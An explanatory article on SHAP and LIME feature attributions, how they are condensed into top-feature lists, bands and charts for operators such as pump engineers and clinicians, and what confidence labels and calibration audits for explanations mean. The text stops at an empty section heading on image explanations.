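# Explanation confidence and top-feature attributions in reports to operators of machine-learning models

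## What an operator is shown and how attributions are computed

Organisations use machine-learning models to score individual cases, such as a loan application, a card payment or a factory pump. The score often goes to an operator, the person who decides what to do about the case. Operators usually know the work well but know little about machine learning. Many systems therefore show, next to the score, a short list of the inputs that moved it most, with the size and direction of each input's effect. Some also show a label indicating how much to trust the list. Calculating the inputs' effects is called feature attribution, and two of the most popular methods are SHAP and LIME. Both need only the outputs of a trained model, so they can be applied to models too complex to read directly.

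### What is on the screen

For a study with fraud analysts, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, built a screen that resembles the tools of professional risk teams. It first shows the prediction as a risk score between 0 and 1, along with the score's percentile in the dataset and a plot of the distribution of scores. A bar chart then shows the four features with the largest attributions. Reason codes accompany the chart. These are short sentences, such as "Age value of 70 is high", that the software generates from the attributions by a fixed rule. Analysts can also look up the raw values of the case.

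The card-payment data in that study had 54 features, so a chart of four leaves out 50. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) note in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that explanations often show only a handful of features to avoid overwhelming the user, and that for many users the ranking matters more than the exact values.

Each entry in the list has an impact, which is the size of the attribution, and a direction, which is its sign. Some products report both on a coarser scale. AWS's *VariableImpactExplanation* documents how Amazon's fraud-detection service, which closed to new customers in November 2025, rates impact from 0 to 5 and gives direction as "increased" or "decreased" risk. The underlying value is in log-odds, usually between −10 and +10, and is positive when the variable raised the risk score.

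Some reports also include a confidence label for the explanation, though the fraud-review screen had none. Such a label can be based on the reliability score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which measures how far different types of model agree on the explanation of a single case. Above 0.7, the explanation can be reported with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it is tentative, and below 0.5 nobody should treat any single model's explanation as definitive. Other labels are based on other properties, but all of them concern the list of reasons, which can be highly reliable even when the prediction is highly uncertain. In the user study in *FINCH* (2025), which tested a tool for visualising explanations, one participant mistook the explanation's uncertainty for the prediction's, although all participants reported high experience in machine learning.

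### Feature, reference and attribution

A feature is one input to the model, such as a temperature reading or the age of an account. An attribution is a signed number for how much one feature moved one prediction away from a reference prediction. The reference is the case, or population of cases, used for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: a fixed point such as all zeros, the population average, or cases from the training data. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* uses the example of a model that predicts how long a bike ride will last. The model's reference is the median ride, so each attribution is the number of minutes a feature adds or subtracts relative to the median. The same ride could have quite different attributions with another reference.

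SHAP and several related methods aim at a property called additivity. The reference prediction plus all the attributions equals the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the case $x$, $\phi_0$ is the reference prediction, and $\phi_1$ to $\phi_d$ are the attributions of the $d$ features.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) explains the settings that an optimiser recommends for a machine that crushes ore between two rolls. In one scenario, with values altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure drops from 125 bar at the earlier operating point, which is the reference, to 122 bar. The operator now accepts a slightly coarser product, which accounts for −3.5 bar, and the ore going in is coarser too, which accounts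 for +0.5 bar. Adding these attributions to the reference pressure gives the new recommendation (125 − 3.5 + 0.5 = 122).

Engineers can also use additivity to check the calculation. The integrated gradients method computes attributions by adding up the model's slope along a path from the reference to the case. For this method, Google's service compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the predictions for the reference and the case, and returns the mismatch as an approximation error. Google Cloud's *Improving explanations* advises users to consider changing the configuration if that error exceeds 0.05.

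### Dividing the credit

Additivity fixes the total of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features, which is difficult whenever features interact. Suppose a score is 0.4 when features A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and the reference is a case with neither. Removing either feature from the full case lowers the score by 0.4, so crediting each feature with the drop its removal causes would give a total of 0.8, twice the 0.4 to be divided. Adding either feature alone to the reference leaves the score at 0, so crediting each with what it adds on its own would give a total of 0.

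SHAP splits the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. A feature's attribution is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Whichever of A and B is added first contributes 0, and the other contributes 0.4. Each therefore averages 0.2, and the two attributions sum to 0.4 as they should.

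For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ is any group of them that does not contain feature $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest take their values from the reference. The difference in the large brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two features, each fraction is 1/2, so A's attribution is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, as before.

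This rule has a mathematical justification. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties. The attributions must sum correctly. A feature that is missing from the case must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. This justification is limited because the theorem takes $v$ as given, so somebody still has to decide what the model's output "without" a feature means. Sarpong and Commey stress that this choice is consequential, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in that choice.

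The formula also requires a lot of computation because it runs over every group of features, and $d$ features form $2^d$ groups. The ore-crushing problem has 22 features, which makes about 4.2 million groups, each needing at least one run of the optimiser. In practice, software samples some of the groups and estimates the rest of the sum. KernelSHAP, a general-purpose estimator from Lundberg and Lee, took about six minutes per explanation on the ore-crushing problem with 1,000 samples. Darm and colleagues got nearly identical attributions in about eight seconds by using the slopes of the optimiser's solution. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values with a manageable amount of computation. When software relies on random samples, a second run can give slightly different numbers.

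### LIME: a straight line around one case

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), produces a similar-looking list by a different method. It is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be simple near a single case. LIME generates many variations on the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the list shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

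For data in tables the standard software does this in a particular way, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) set out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. First it cuts the range of each numerical feature into bins, by default four, with about equal numbers of training cases in each. To make a variation, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from within that bin. It then records a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the original case and a 0 for each that did not. Writing $z$ for this row of ones and zeros, the software chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

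$$\sum_{k} \pi_k \,\bigl(f(x_k) - \beta^{\top} z_k\bigr)^2$$

where $x_k$ is the $k$-th variation and $\pi_k$ is its weight. (The row $z_k$ includes a constant 1, for the intercept, and the software may add a penalty that favours simpler fits.) The weight shrinks as more features leave the original bin. Because of the bins, a line in the resulting list refers to a range, for example "temperature between 70 and 85 degrees", and not to temperature in general. Other versions skip the bins: *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the many variants, describes tabular sampling in which each feature either keeps its value or takes a random or reference value.

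Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed this procedure on simple models and found that, for linear models, its coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise. Unlike SHAP, LIME does not force its fitted line through the prediction itself, so its attributions need not sum to an exact total. Still, Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if one replaces LIME's weights with a specific set and drops the penalty, which is how KernelSHAP works.

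### A pump with a 54% risk of failure

Take an invented model of pump failure, small enough to check by hand. It has three features, each of which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not:

risk = 0.09 + 0.20 × (high vibration) + 0.10 × (high temperature) + 0.15 × (serviced this quarter)

One pump in five in the fleet has high vibration, half run at high temperature, and half were serviced this quarter, so the fleet averages of these features are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. With the fleet as the reference, the reference prediction is the average risk, 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.075 = 0.255.

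Suppose an engineer gets a report on a pump for which all three conditions hold. The model's score is 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.54. The model has no interactions, so the order in which features are added makes no difference. If we also treat the features as independent, each feature's Shapley attribution is its weight times this pump's value minus the fleet average, or weight × (value − average).

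| Feature | Weight in the model | This pump | Fleet average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High vibration | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.16 |
| Serviced this quarter | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.075 |
| High temperature | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |

The sum works out: 0.255 + 0.16 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.54. (Readers who look up this shortcut in Lundberg and Lee will find the model's constant term, here 0.09, printed as the reference prediction. That would give a total of 0.375. The base value they define elsewhere in the paper, the average prediction, is the one that makes the attributions add up.)

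The sign of an attribution also depends on the comparison. A pump with high vibration that runs cool and had no recent service scores 0.29. Its attributions are +0.16 for vibration, −0.05 for temperature and −0.075 for service. The last two are negative because half the fleet runs hot and half had a recent service. A negative attribution means only that the feature's value made the output lower than it would otherwise have been. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a case from dairy processing, explains that a negative SHAP value in its monitoring model moves the prediction towards "normal", relative to the model's average output, and does not mean that the feature makes the model less accurate.

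LIME would give the engineer different numbers for the pump at 0.54, though both sets are correct. The model is linear in its three conditions, so a LIME fit without a penalty would return the weights themselves, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Adding these to 0.09, the score of a pump with none of the conditions, also gives 0.54.

The engineer's screen might show a failure risk of 54% against a fleet average of 25.5%, with SHAP attributing +16 points to high vibration, +7.5 to service this quarter and +5 to high temperature, and with explanation confidence marked high. The engineer has to decide whether to stop the machine, which is the kind of situation Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind when they described trusting a prediction as trusting it enough to take some action based on it. The attributions add up correctly, but they would do so even if 54% were badly wrong, because they divide up whatever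 number the model produces. They also describe the model's output, so the points for a recent service show that it raised the score, but don't establish that servicing makes pumps fail. The engineer still has to judge whether these three reasons are grounds to trust the prediction or to act on the pump.

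## How impact and direction are summarised for non-specialists

The report on the invented pump could list all three features. Real models often have hundreds, so software has to reduce a long table of attributions to a few lines. It ranks the features by impact, keeps the top few, often replaces the numbers with bands or plus signs, attaches a direction, and puts the result into words. Each step makes the report quicker to read but discards something an operator might need.

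### Ranking the features and cutting the list

Software usually ranks features by the absolute size of their effect and keeps a fixed number of them. A feature that lowered the score by 10 points therefore ranks above one that raised it by 5. DataRobot's *XEMP Prediction Explanations*, which covers a commercial machine-learning platform, gives a default of three features and a maximum of ten. SAP's *Prediction Explanations*, which covers a prediction tool for business users, also gives a maximum of ten.

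A designer can instead leave out attributions below a set size. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) built a table of loan applications that shades each cell according to its attribution, and they left out any effect smaller than one percentage point. The number of reasons shown then varies from case to case, whereas a fixed count would add minor reasons to a case with only one real reason and omit real ones from a case with twelve.

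Listing only the top feature can mislead even when there are just three features. The pump with high vibration that runs cool and had no recent service scores 29%, against a fleet average of 25.5%. A one-line report would show "high vibration, +16 points", although the score is only 3.5 points above average, because the two unlisted features together lowered it by 12.5 points.

In larger models, many small attributions can also add up. Suppose a score is 40 points above the reference prediction and the three listed features account for +10, +8 and +7. The remaining 15 points come from features whose attributions are too small to list, but which together contribute more than the top listed feature.

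Because SHAP attributions are additive, this remainder can be found by subtracting the reference prediction and the listed attributions from the score. SAP's tool prints it as two extra lines, "Positive Others" and "Negative Others". Separating the signs is useful because a net remainder near zero could mean either that the unlisted features hardly matter or that two large groups of them cancel out. A short list also doesn't show how close the last listed feature's attribution was to the next one's. If they were very close, a second run might swap the two features.

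### Bands and plus signs

Many products replace numerical attributions with a few grades. DataRobot shows +++, ++ or + for strong, medium or weak positive influence, and minus signs for negative influence. SAP rescales each attribution to a "strength" that does not depend on the units of the prediction. It suggests calling strengths below 1 small, those from 1 up to 3 meaningful, and those of 3 or more strong.

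SAP's example is an employee with a predicted 64% chance of leaving the company. The employee's age of 67 has a strength of 6.83, labelled "strong positive", and their salary of 86,000 has a strength of −1.60, labelled "meaningful negative". A poor performance rating (0.88) and full-time employment (0.04) are both labelled "small positive", although the first strength is 22 times the second. The performance rating would have moved up a band if its strength had been 1.00.

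Bands suit attributions that vary a little between runs, because they don't suggest more precision than the numbers have. However, the operator can't add bands together, so there is no way to tell from the symbols whether one +++ outweighs two −−. SAP also warns that its strengths cannot be read as probabilities, so the 6.83 for age does not mean 6.83 percentage points.

### Direction depends on the outcome and the reference

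Readers need to know which outcome the score measures to interpret the sign of an attribution. The pump has a 54% risk of failure and therefore a 46% chance of avoiding failure. If the software explained the chance of avoiding failure instead, every attribution would keep its size but change its sign, and high vibration would appear as −16 points rather than +16.

The words "positive" and "negative" can also confuse readers, who may take them to mean good and bad. *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025) describes a tool for child-welfare screeners in which a "positive" contribution raises the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home. Zytek's interfaces therefore call features that raise this chance "Risk" and those that lower it "Protective". For a neutral outcome, such as a house price, "raises the estimate" is just as clear.

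A feature can also push against the final prediction. DataRobot gives the example of a 107-year-old woman with a broken hip and excellent blood pressure. Her predicted risk of returning to hospital is very high, but blood pressure is listed with a negative influence because it lowered the score slightly. An operator who expects every listed feature to support the score could take this for a mistake. Software that listed only supporting features would leave blood pressure out.

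Direction and rank also depend on the reference. The report on the pump at 54% compared it with the whole fleet, but the engineer may instead want to know why it scores higher than other recently serviced pumps. If vibration and high temperature are as common among those pumps as in the whole fleet, their average score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.33, which becomes the new reference prediction.

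| | Compared with the whole fleet | Compared with recently serviced pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prediction | 0.255 | 0.33 |
| High vibration | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Serviced this quarter | +0.075 | 0 |
| High temperature | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Prediction | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The attribution for recent service falls from second place to zero because every pump in the new comparison group had also been serviced recently. Neither the pump nor the model has changed, and both columns add up. The columns differ because they compare the pump with different groups, and an engineer who sees only the list cannot tell which group was used. Adding four words, such as "compared with the fleet", would make this clear.

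### Units

For a model that predicts an amount, attributions can have the same units as the prediction. In SAP's tool, a contribution of 10 to a prediction in US dollars is 10 dollars. Models that predict probabilities are harder to summarise, because many of them work internally in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

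$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An attribution of +0.8 in log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. It raises a 10% risk to about 20%, a 50% risk to about 69%, and a 90% risk to about 95%, which are increases of about 10, 19 and 5 percentage points.

For this reason, software cannot relabel a list of log-odds as percentage points. Suppose the reference prediction is 10% and two features each have an attribution of +0.8. The first to be added raises the risk from 10% to about 20%, a gain of 10 points, and the second raises it to about 36%, a gain of 16. The gains differ only because of the order. Software can instead compute the Shapley values on the probabilities. Averaging over both orders gives each feature about 13 points, and the list then adds up in percentage points, which most operators already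 use.

### Features that share the credit

Features that carry the same information split the credit between them, which can lower the ranking of an important signal. Suppose the pump has three vibration sensors that always give the same reading, and the model spreads the weight of 0.20 evenly among them. Each sensor then gets about +0.053, a third of the original +0.16. The predictions do not change, but recent service now ranks first with +0.075, so a one-line report would leave out vibration.

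The split can also be arbitrary. If training had put all the weight on one sensor, that sensor would get +0.16 and the other two would get nothing, but the predictions would again be identical. Some versions of the Shapley value fill in absent features with values that fit the known ones, and these versions can give some of the credit to a sensor that the model ignores.

Designers often group related features. For example, a report can add the attributions of three vibration sensors and show them as one line, "vibration, +0.16", however the model divided the weight among them. The list remains additive, but the sum can differ from the value the group would get as a single player in the Shapley calculation. If a score is 0.4 when features A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, each feature gets 0.133, so A and B sum to 0.267. Treated as one player against C, the pair would get 0.2. A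 report that shows groups should therefore use the same method for all of them.

Grouping can also hide opposing contributions. If the highest temperature of the day contributed +9 points and the average temperature −8, the group shows +1, and temperature looks irrelevant. Designers also usually group features by meaning, such as one group per component, so related features in different groups still split the attribution.

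### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

Several kinds of chart can show the same attributions. A bar chart shows each feature as a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot starts at the reference prediction and lays the bars end to end, ending at the model's prediction. A force plot places the bars along one horizontal line, with the features that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

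In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 546 participants in total, to test how well people without specialist training read these charts. The researchers expected waterfall and force plots to work better because both show how the attributions add up to the prediction.

The first experiment had 267 participants from an online panel, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They looked at a model that estimated Boston house prices from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, each for a different house, and answered nine questions per chart. Two questions were about the most important features, four about direction, and three about the combined effect of several features.

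Participants in the study answered questions about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even questions about combined effects, which waterfall plots should make easier. They did worse with force plots and rated them as less informative. The study's log-odds estimates convert to about an 87% chance that a typical participant would answer an importance question correctly with a bar chart, and 77% with a force plot. The gap appeared mainly among people who saw the force plot first, so practice with another chart may have helped.

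Participants had difficulty with questions about direction and combined effects, whichever chart they used. For a typical participant with a bar chart, the chance of a correct answer fell to about 44% on direction and 49% on combined effects, although one unusually hard question of each type lowered these figures.

The second experiment, with 279 new participants, tested whether awkward design had caused the poor results in the first. The redesigned waterfall plot ran from top to bottom instead of bottom to top, and the redesigned force plot put features that raised the price on the right, as the other charts do. Neither change produced a clear improvement. Force plots seemed to do less badly than in the first experiment, but the evidence for that difference was weak.

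People with more experience did not appear to benefit from the more complex charts, although Collaris and colleagues had also expected them to. In the combined data, people who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work as well as waterfall plots. The force plot's horizontal layout may be part of its problem, but the experiments did not test the layout separately from the rest of the design.

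In one of the hard questions, participants had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% expected the prediction to go up or down. A SHAP attribution compares the feature's current value with the reference and does not give the effect of changing it. For example, if a model rates pumps as at risk when they are either very cold or very hot, a very cold pump could have a positive attribution for temperature, yet warming it would lower its risk score.

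Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper, and nothing in the charts discouraged this. A bar chart of LIME coefficients looks the same as these charts, although versions of LIME without bins do estimate the effect of a small change. The operator therefore needs to know which method produced the bars.

The participants were lay readers answering quiz questions about houses, with nothing at stake. An engineer who knows pumps might do better, or might have stronger assumptions about what each feature does. Still, a bar chart seems a sensible default, with a written note explaining the comparison.

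### A display for wind-turbine analysts

Designers who work with the eventual readers find other problems, often with the features themselves. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of a display built for the energy company Iberdrola with a configurable system named Sibyl. The model predicts whether a turbine's brake pads will fail. Analysts check its predictions and send summaries to maintenance engineers, who generally don't see the model's output directly. The engineers decide what inspections and repairs the turbines need, and inspections are expensive and can be dangerous.

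The early model had around 1,400 features, and the later version in Zytek's thesis had about 300. Its main explanation page lists features with the largest absolute contributions first, using red for "Risk" and blue for "Protective". After feedback from the analysts, the team added a legend explaining the colours in terms of failure and let analysts open a plot of any feature from the list. Analysts can also filter the list by turbine component or show only features that raise the risk.

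Zytek tested the display with two of the company's analysts, who spent 40 minutes reviewing 20 turbines from historical data. They gave three pages the top rating for usefulness, including the feature list, but found it confusing that each feature had both a value and a contribution. The values meant little to them because the features were minimums, maximums, averages and standard deviations of sensor signals. Features from the same signal also sometimes had very different contributions. Zytek suggests merging the contributions for each signal into one and either leaving out the values or showing a simplified plot of the signal.

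The two analysts also disagreed about what to include in the summaries for the engineers. One would have left out the explanations until people trusted the system more. The other would have included the relevant components and a comparison with other turbines, and wanted a measure of how uncertain the prediction was. A trial with two people can identify points of confusion but can't measure how common they are.

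### A display for intensive-care staff

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes a display designed at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh for a model that uses 146 features to predict whether a child in intensive care will die in hospital. The researchers made five prototypes from SHAP attributions and discussed them with 21 nurses and doctors in three focus groups.

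The staff preferred to see risk as a percentage rather than as odds, and to see one line per measurement, such as blood pressure, rather than a separate line for each feature derived from it. Nurses tended to want a simple, fixed display with information they could act on, while doctors preferred one they could explore. Some participants found the force plot confusing, so the final version uses a bar chart with the bars sorted by size.

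They also asked for the baseline risk to be more prominent, pointing out that a predicted risk of 40% is more worrying if the baseline is 2%. The baseline risk is the same thing as the reference prediction, and the final display puts it at the top next to the patient's own risk.

The final display also uses plainer wording. One feature was labelled "Cr change from min > 0.35", meaning that the patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen by more than 0.35 from its lowest value. The display now shows "Cr has increased since minimum value" when the user points at the group. This wording omits the amount of the increase, which the staff considered useful to know, so a table below the chart gives the raw values and a plot shows the readings over time.

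A correct and clearly worded line can still lack the context readers need to judge its importance. For example, a low score on a test of consciousness raises the predicted risk of death, but staff would worry less if they knew the patient was sedated at the time. Barda and colleagues left treatments out of the final display because they expected it to be part of the hospital's electronic records, which already contain them.

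The study recorded preferences but did not test whether staff read the final display correctly. Experiments by Collaris and colleagues give reason for caution, since participants rated waterfall plots about as informative as bar charts but still misread both.

### Turning attributions into sentences

The last step is to write out the reasons. Fixed templates, like the reason codes on the fraud-review screen, are predictable but stiff. People write more naturally but often claim more than the attributions support. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, an analyst's summary describes a brake pad as "predicted to fail because of an increase in the brake caliper temperature". An engineer could easily read this as a diagnosis of the turbine, but the attribution only describes what raised the model's score.

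Language models can now write such summaries. Zytek's system, Explingo, takes the features with the largest absolute SHAP values and gives a language model the name, value and attribution of each, along with a sentence on what the model being explained predicts. Users can add a few hand-written examples to set the style. Given a living area of 2,090 square feet and an attribution of 16,382.07, the language model should write that the house's fairly large living space added about $16,000 to the predicted price.

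Explingo used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to write the summaries and to grade them. The grader checked whether each summary was accurate and whether it included every feature, value and direction that GPT-4o was given to summarise. On two test sets of 50 summaries each, one for accuracy and one for completeness, its grades matched human ones 96% of the time. A summary with a perfect completeness grade still covers only the top few features, because GPT-4o was not given the others.

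With a simple prompt and no examples, every summary passed the accuracy check, but the text was long and awkward. Adding five hand-written examples made the summaries shorter and closer to the desired style, but average accuracy fell to about 78%. Some of this drop may be due to grading errors. The grader rejected a correct summary about a mushroom, and Zytek speculates that this was because of the language model's caution about poisonous mushrooms.

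Comparative words caused a more basic problem. In one set of summaries, about malware in PDF files, the hand-written examples used phrases such as "larger total size". In the two best-performing set-ups, the grader marked every generated summary in that set as inaccurate, probably because it had no information about the usual size of a PDF. A better language model would have the same problem, because a feature's value and attribution do not show whether the value is large. Even a positive attribution can come from an unusually small value that raises the score. Zytek proposes supplying the average or distribution of each feature, to give words like "larger" a basis for comparison.

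## What a confidence label on an explanation means

The screen in the pump example shows a 54% risk of failure, three reasons, and a label rating explanation confidence as high. An engineer could interpret that label in at least five ways, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | What would confirm it for the pump |
|---|---|
| The prediction is correct | The pump fails |
| A rerun would list the same features | The software explains the same score again and produces the same list |
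| The features match what the model used | Changing the listed features moves the model's score as the list implies |
| An equally accurate model would give the same reasons | Another model, just as good at predicting failures, produces the same list |
| Changing a feature would change the outcome | Pumps that crews leave unserviced, chosen at random, fail less often |

### The five claims on the pump

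If the pump's risk score is accurate, 46% of pumps with this score do not fail. An engineer who reads the screen as "this pump will fail" would be right only 54% of the time, even though the attributions are exact.

A confident prediction can also have an unstable explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that denies an applicant a loan with high confidence. SHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. A second run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history instead, although the prediction has the same confidence.

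Checks on predictions can miss a problem with explanations. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a reliable model and a compromised one that score identically on every check of their predictions, including accuracy and calibration. Checking their explanations distinguishes the two. Their accuracy in use does too, but only after the compromised model has started making decisions.

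For the pump, a rerun gives the same list as long as the software uses the whole fleet as its reference. Suppose the software instead draws 20 pumps at random to save time, and 14 of them happen to be recently serviced while 10 run hot. The attribution for service becomes 0.15 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.045, which is below the 0.05 for high temperature. A two-line report would then list temperature instead of service.

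A list of top features can be the same on every rerun and still not match the model. Software that printed "vibration, service, temperature" for every pump, without running the model, would pass any rerun test. Hwang and colleagues found a less extreme case when they condensed SHAP's reference population into a few weighted typical cases. The lists became much more repeatable, but for a decision tree trained on one credit dataset, 89% of them had a top three that differed from the full-reference list by more than the researchers' threshold, compared with 6% when SHAP used random reference cases. A condensed reference changes the comparison SHAP makes, so a different list is not necessarily wrong.

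A list can match its own model and still differ from the list another good model would give. Suppose the pumps serviced this quarter are exactly those in the old pump hall. A second model could give the weight of 0.15 to "in the old hall" instead of to servicing. Both models would give every pump the same score, but one report would attribute 7.5 points to servicing and the other would attribute them to location.

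Such disagreements are common in real data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on cases where their predictions agreed. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two feature rankings was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. For defendants whom two models both rated as likely to reoffend, the top feature was prior convictions for one model and age for the other.

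None of these comparisons would show the engineer what to do to the pump. Deleting the recent service from the pump's record would lower the model's score from 54% to 39%, but that doesn't show that servicing causes trouble, because crews may service pumps that are already giving trouble.

### Calibration needs a named event

A confidence label is calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often claims with that label are true. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that detects a bee in a photo with 99% confidence. That confidence is calibrated only if 99% of all predictions made with it are correct.

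A confidence percentage states how often some event should occur. When a model predicts that a photo contains a bee, the event is obviously that the photo contains one, but for an explanation somebody has to choose the event before anything can be counted. "Explanation confidence: 90%" could refer to how often the explanation recurs on a rerun, agrees with a rival model's or passes a test of the model's behaviour. A label of "high" is even less clear, because nobody has also stated how often it should be right.

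*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* gives its reliability score a checkable meaning by computing it from four models and testing whether a fifth agrees with them. The score is an average of rank correlations, so a score of 0.75 is not a 75% probability. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with scores above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with scores below 0.5.

An operator could use a label that read "a further model would probably give similar reasons (about 89% of cases like this)". However, the percentages come from that study's datasets and models, and according to the paper, its thresholds need care in a new setting. A team with only one trained model could not compute the score.

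### An audit of 1,000 explanations

Suppose software gives each of 1,000 explanations a confidence of 95%, 70% or 40%. This is the stated probability that the explanation's top three features, in any order, match those from a slower, high-precision computation on the same model. That computation goes through every group of features and uses the whole fleet as the reference. An auditor runs it for all 1,000 cases and counts the matches.

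| Stated confidence | Explanations | Matches | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{frequency}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of explanations in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The result for this audit is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.025. When confidence can take any value, the auditor first has to sort the explanations into bins. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses ten bins of equal width.

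All of the 0.025 error comes from the 95% label, which operators are most likely to act on. They would expect 25 wrong lists among the 500 with that label, but there are 50. An auditor could identify this group from the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group and here is 0.05. The average confidence of 76.5% is above the overall match rate of 74%, so the labels are slightly overconfident on average.

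A low calibration error doesn't make a label useful, either. If the software gave all 1,000 explanations 74% confidence, the ECE would be zero, but the label could not help anyone decide which lists to check. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0. Lower scores are better. The score is about 0.157 for the three labels and 0.192 for the uniform 74%, so the three labels do better despite their calibration error, because they separate good lists from bad ones.

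The size of each group also matters. With 450 matches out of 500, the true rate is probably between 87% and 93%, so the 95% label is almost certainly too high. With 18 matches out of 20, the observed rate is still 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, so the auditor could not tell whether the label was wrong. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) reports how many predictions fall into each confidence bucket alongside its calibration plots, and an audit of explanations should likewise report how many explanations are in each group.

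A group with no overall gap can still contain subgroups that have one. Suppose the 300 explanations at 70% cover 200 pumps and 100 compressors, with 170 matches for the pumps and 40 for the compressors. The total is still 210, so the label passes the audit, but it is too low for pumps (85%) and far too high for compressors (40%). An engineer who works only on compressors could therefore trust the explanations too much.

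The audit also applies only to the event the auditor chose. If the 500 explanations labeled 95% were instead checked against an equally accurate rival model, perhaps only 300 would share its top three features. The label would then be 35 points too high for that event, even though the software hadn't changed and the original audit was correct.

### Combining several properties into one score

Some systems combine several measurements into a single confidence score. For example, an explanation might score 0.95 for stability, because reruns nearly always agree, and 0.45 for fidelity, because the listed features account poorly for the model's output. The average is 0.70, which many scales label "medium". An explanation that scores 0.70 on both gets the same label.

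The two explanations need different responses. An engineer might reasonably use the one with two moderate scores as a rough guide. The other is a list that the software reproduces every time but that does not describe the model well. Rerunning it is the obvious check, but that would only make the engineer more confident in the list.

Taking the lower of the two scores gives 0.45, so a high score for one property can no longer hide a low score for the other. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* uses this rule to combine its certificates for predictions and explanations. Multiplying the scores gives 0.43. This also keeps the result low when one property is weak, but it turns two scores of 0.70 into 0.49, which may make both properties look worse than they are. Whichever rule the designer picks, the operator can't tell from the combined score which property is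 weak. Two separate lines, "reruns agree: high" and "matches the model: low", would show this and take up little more space.

### Scores for explanations of images

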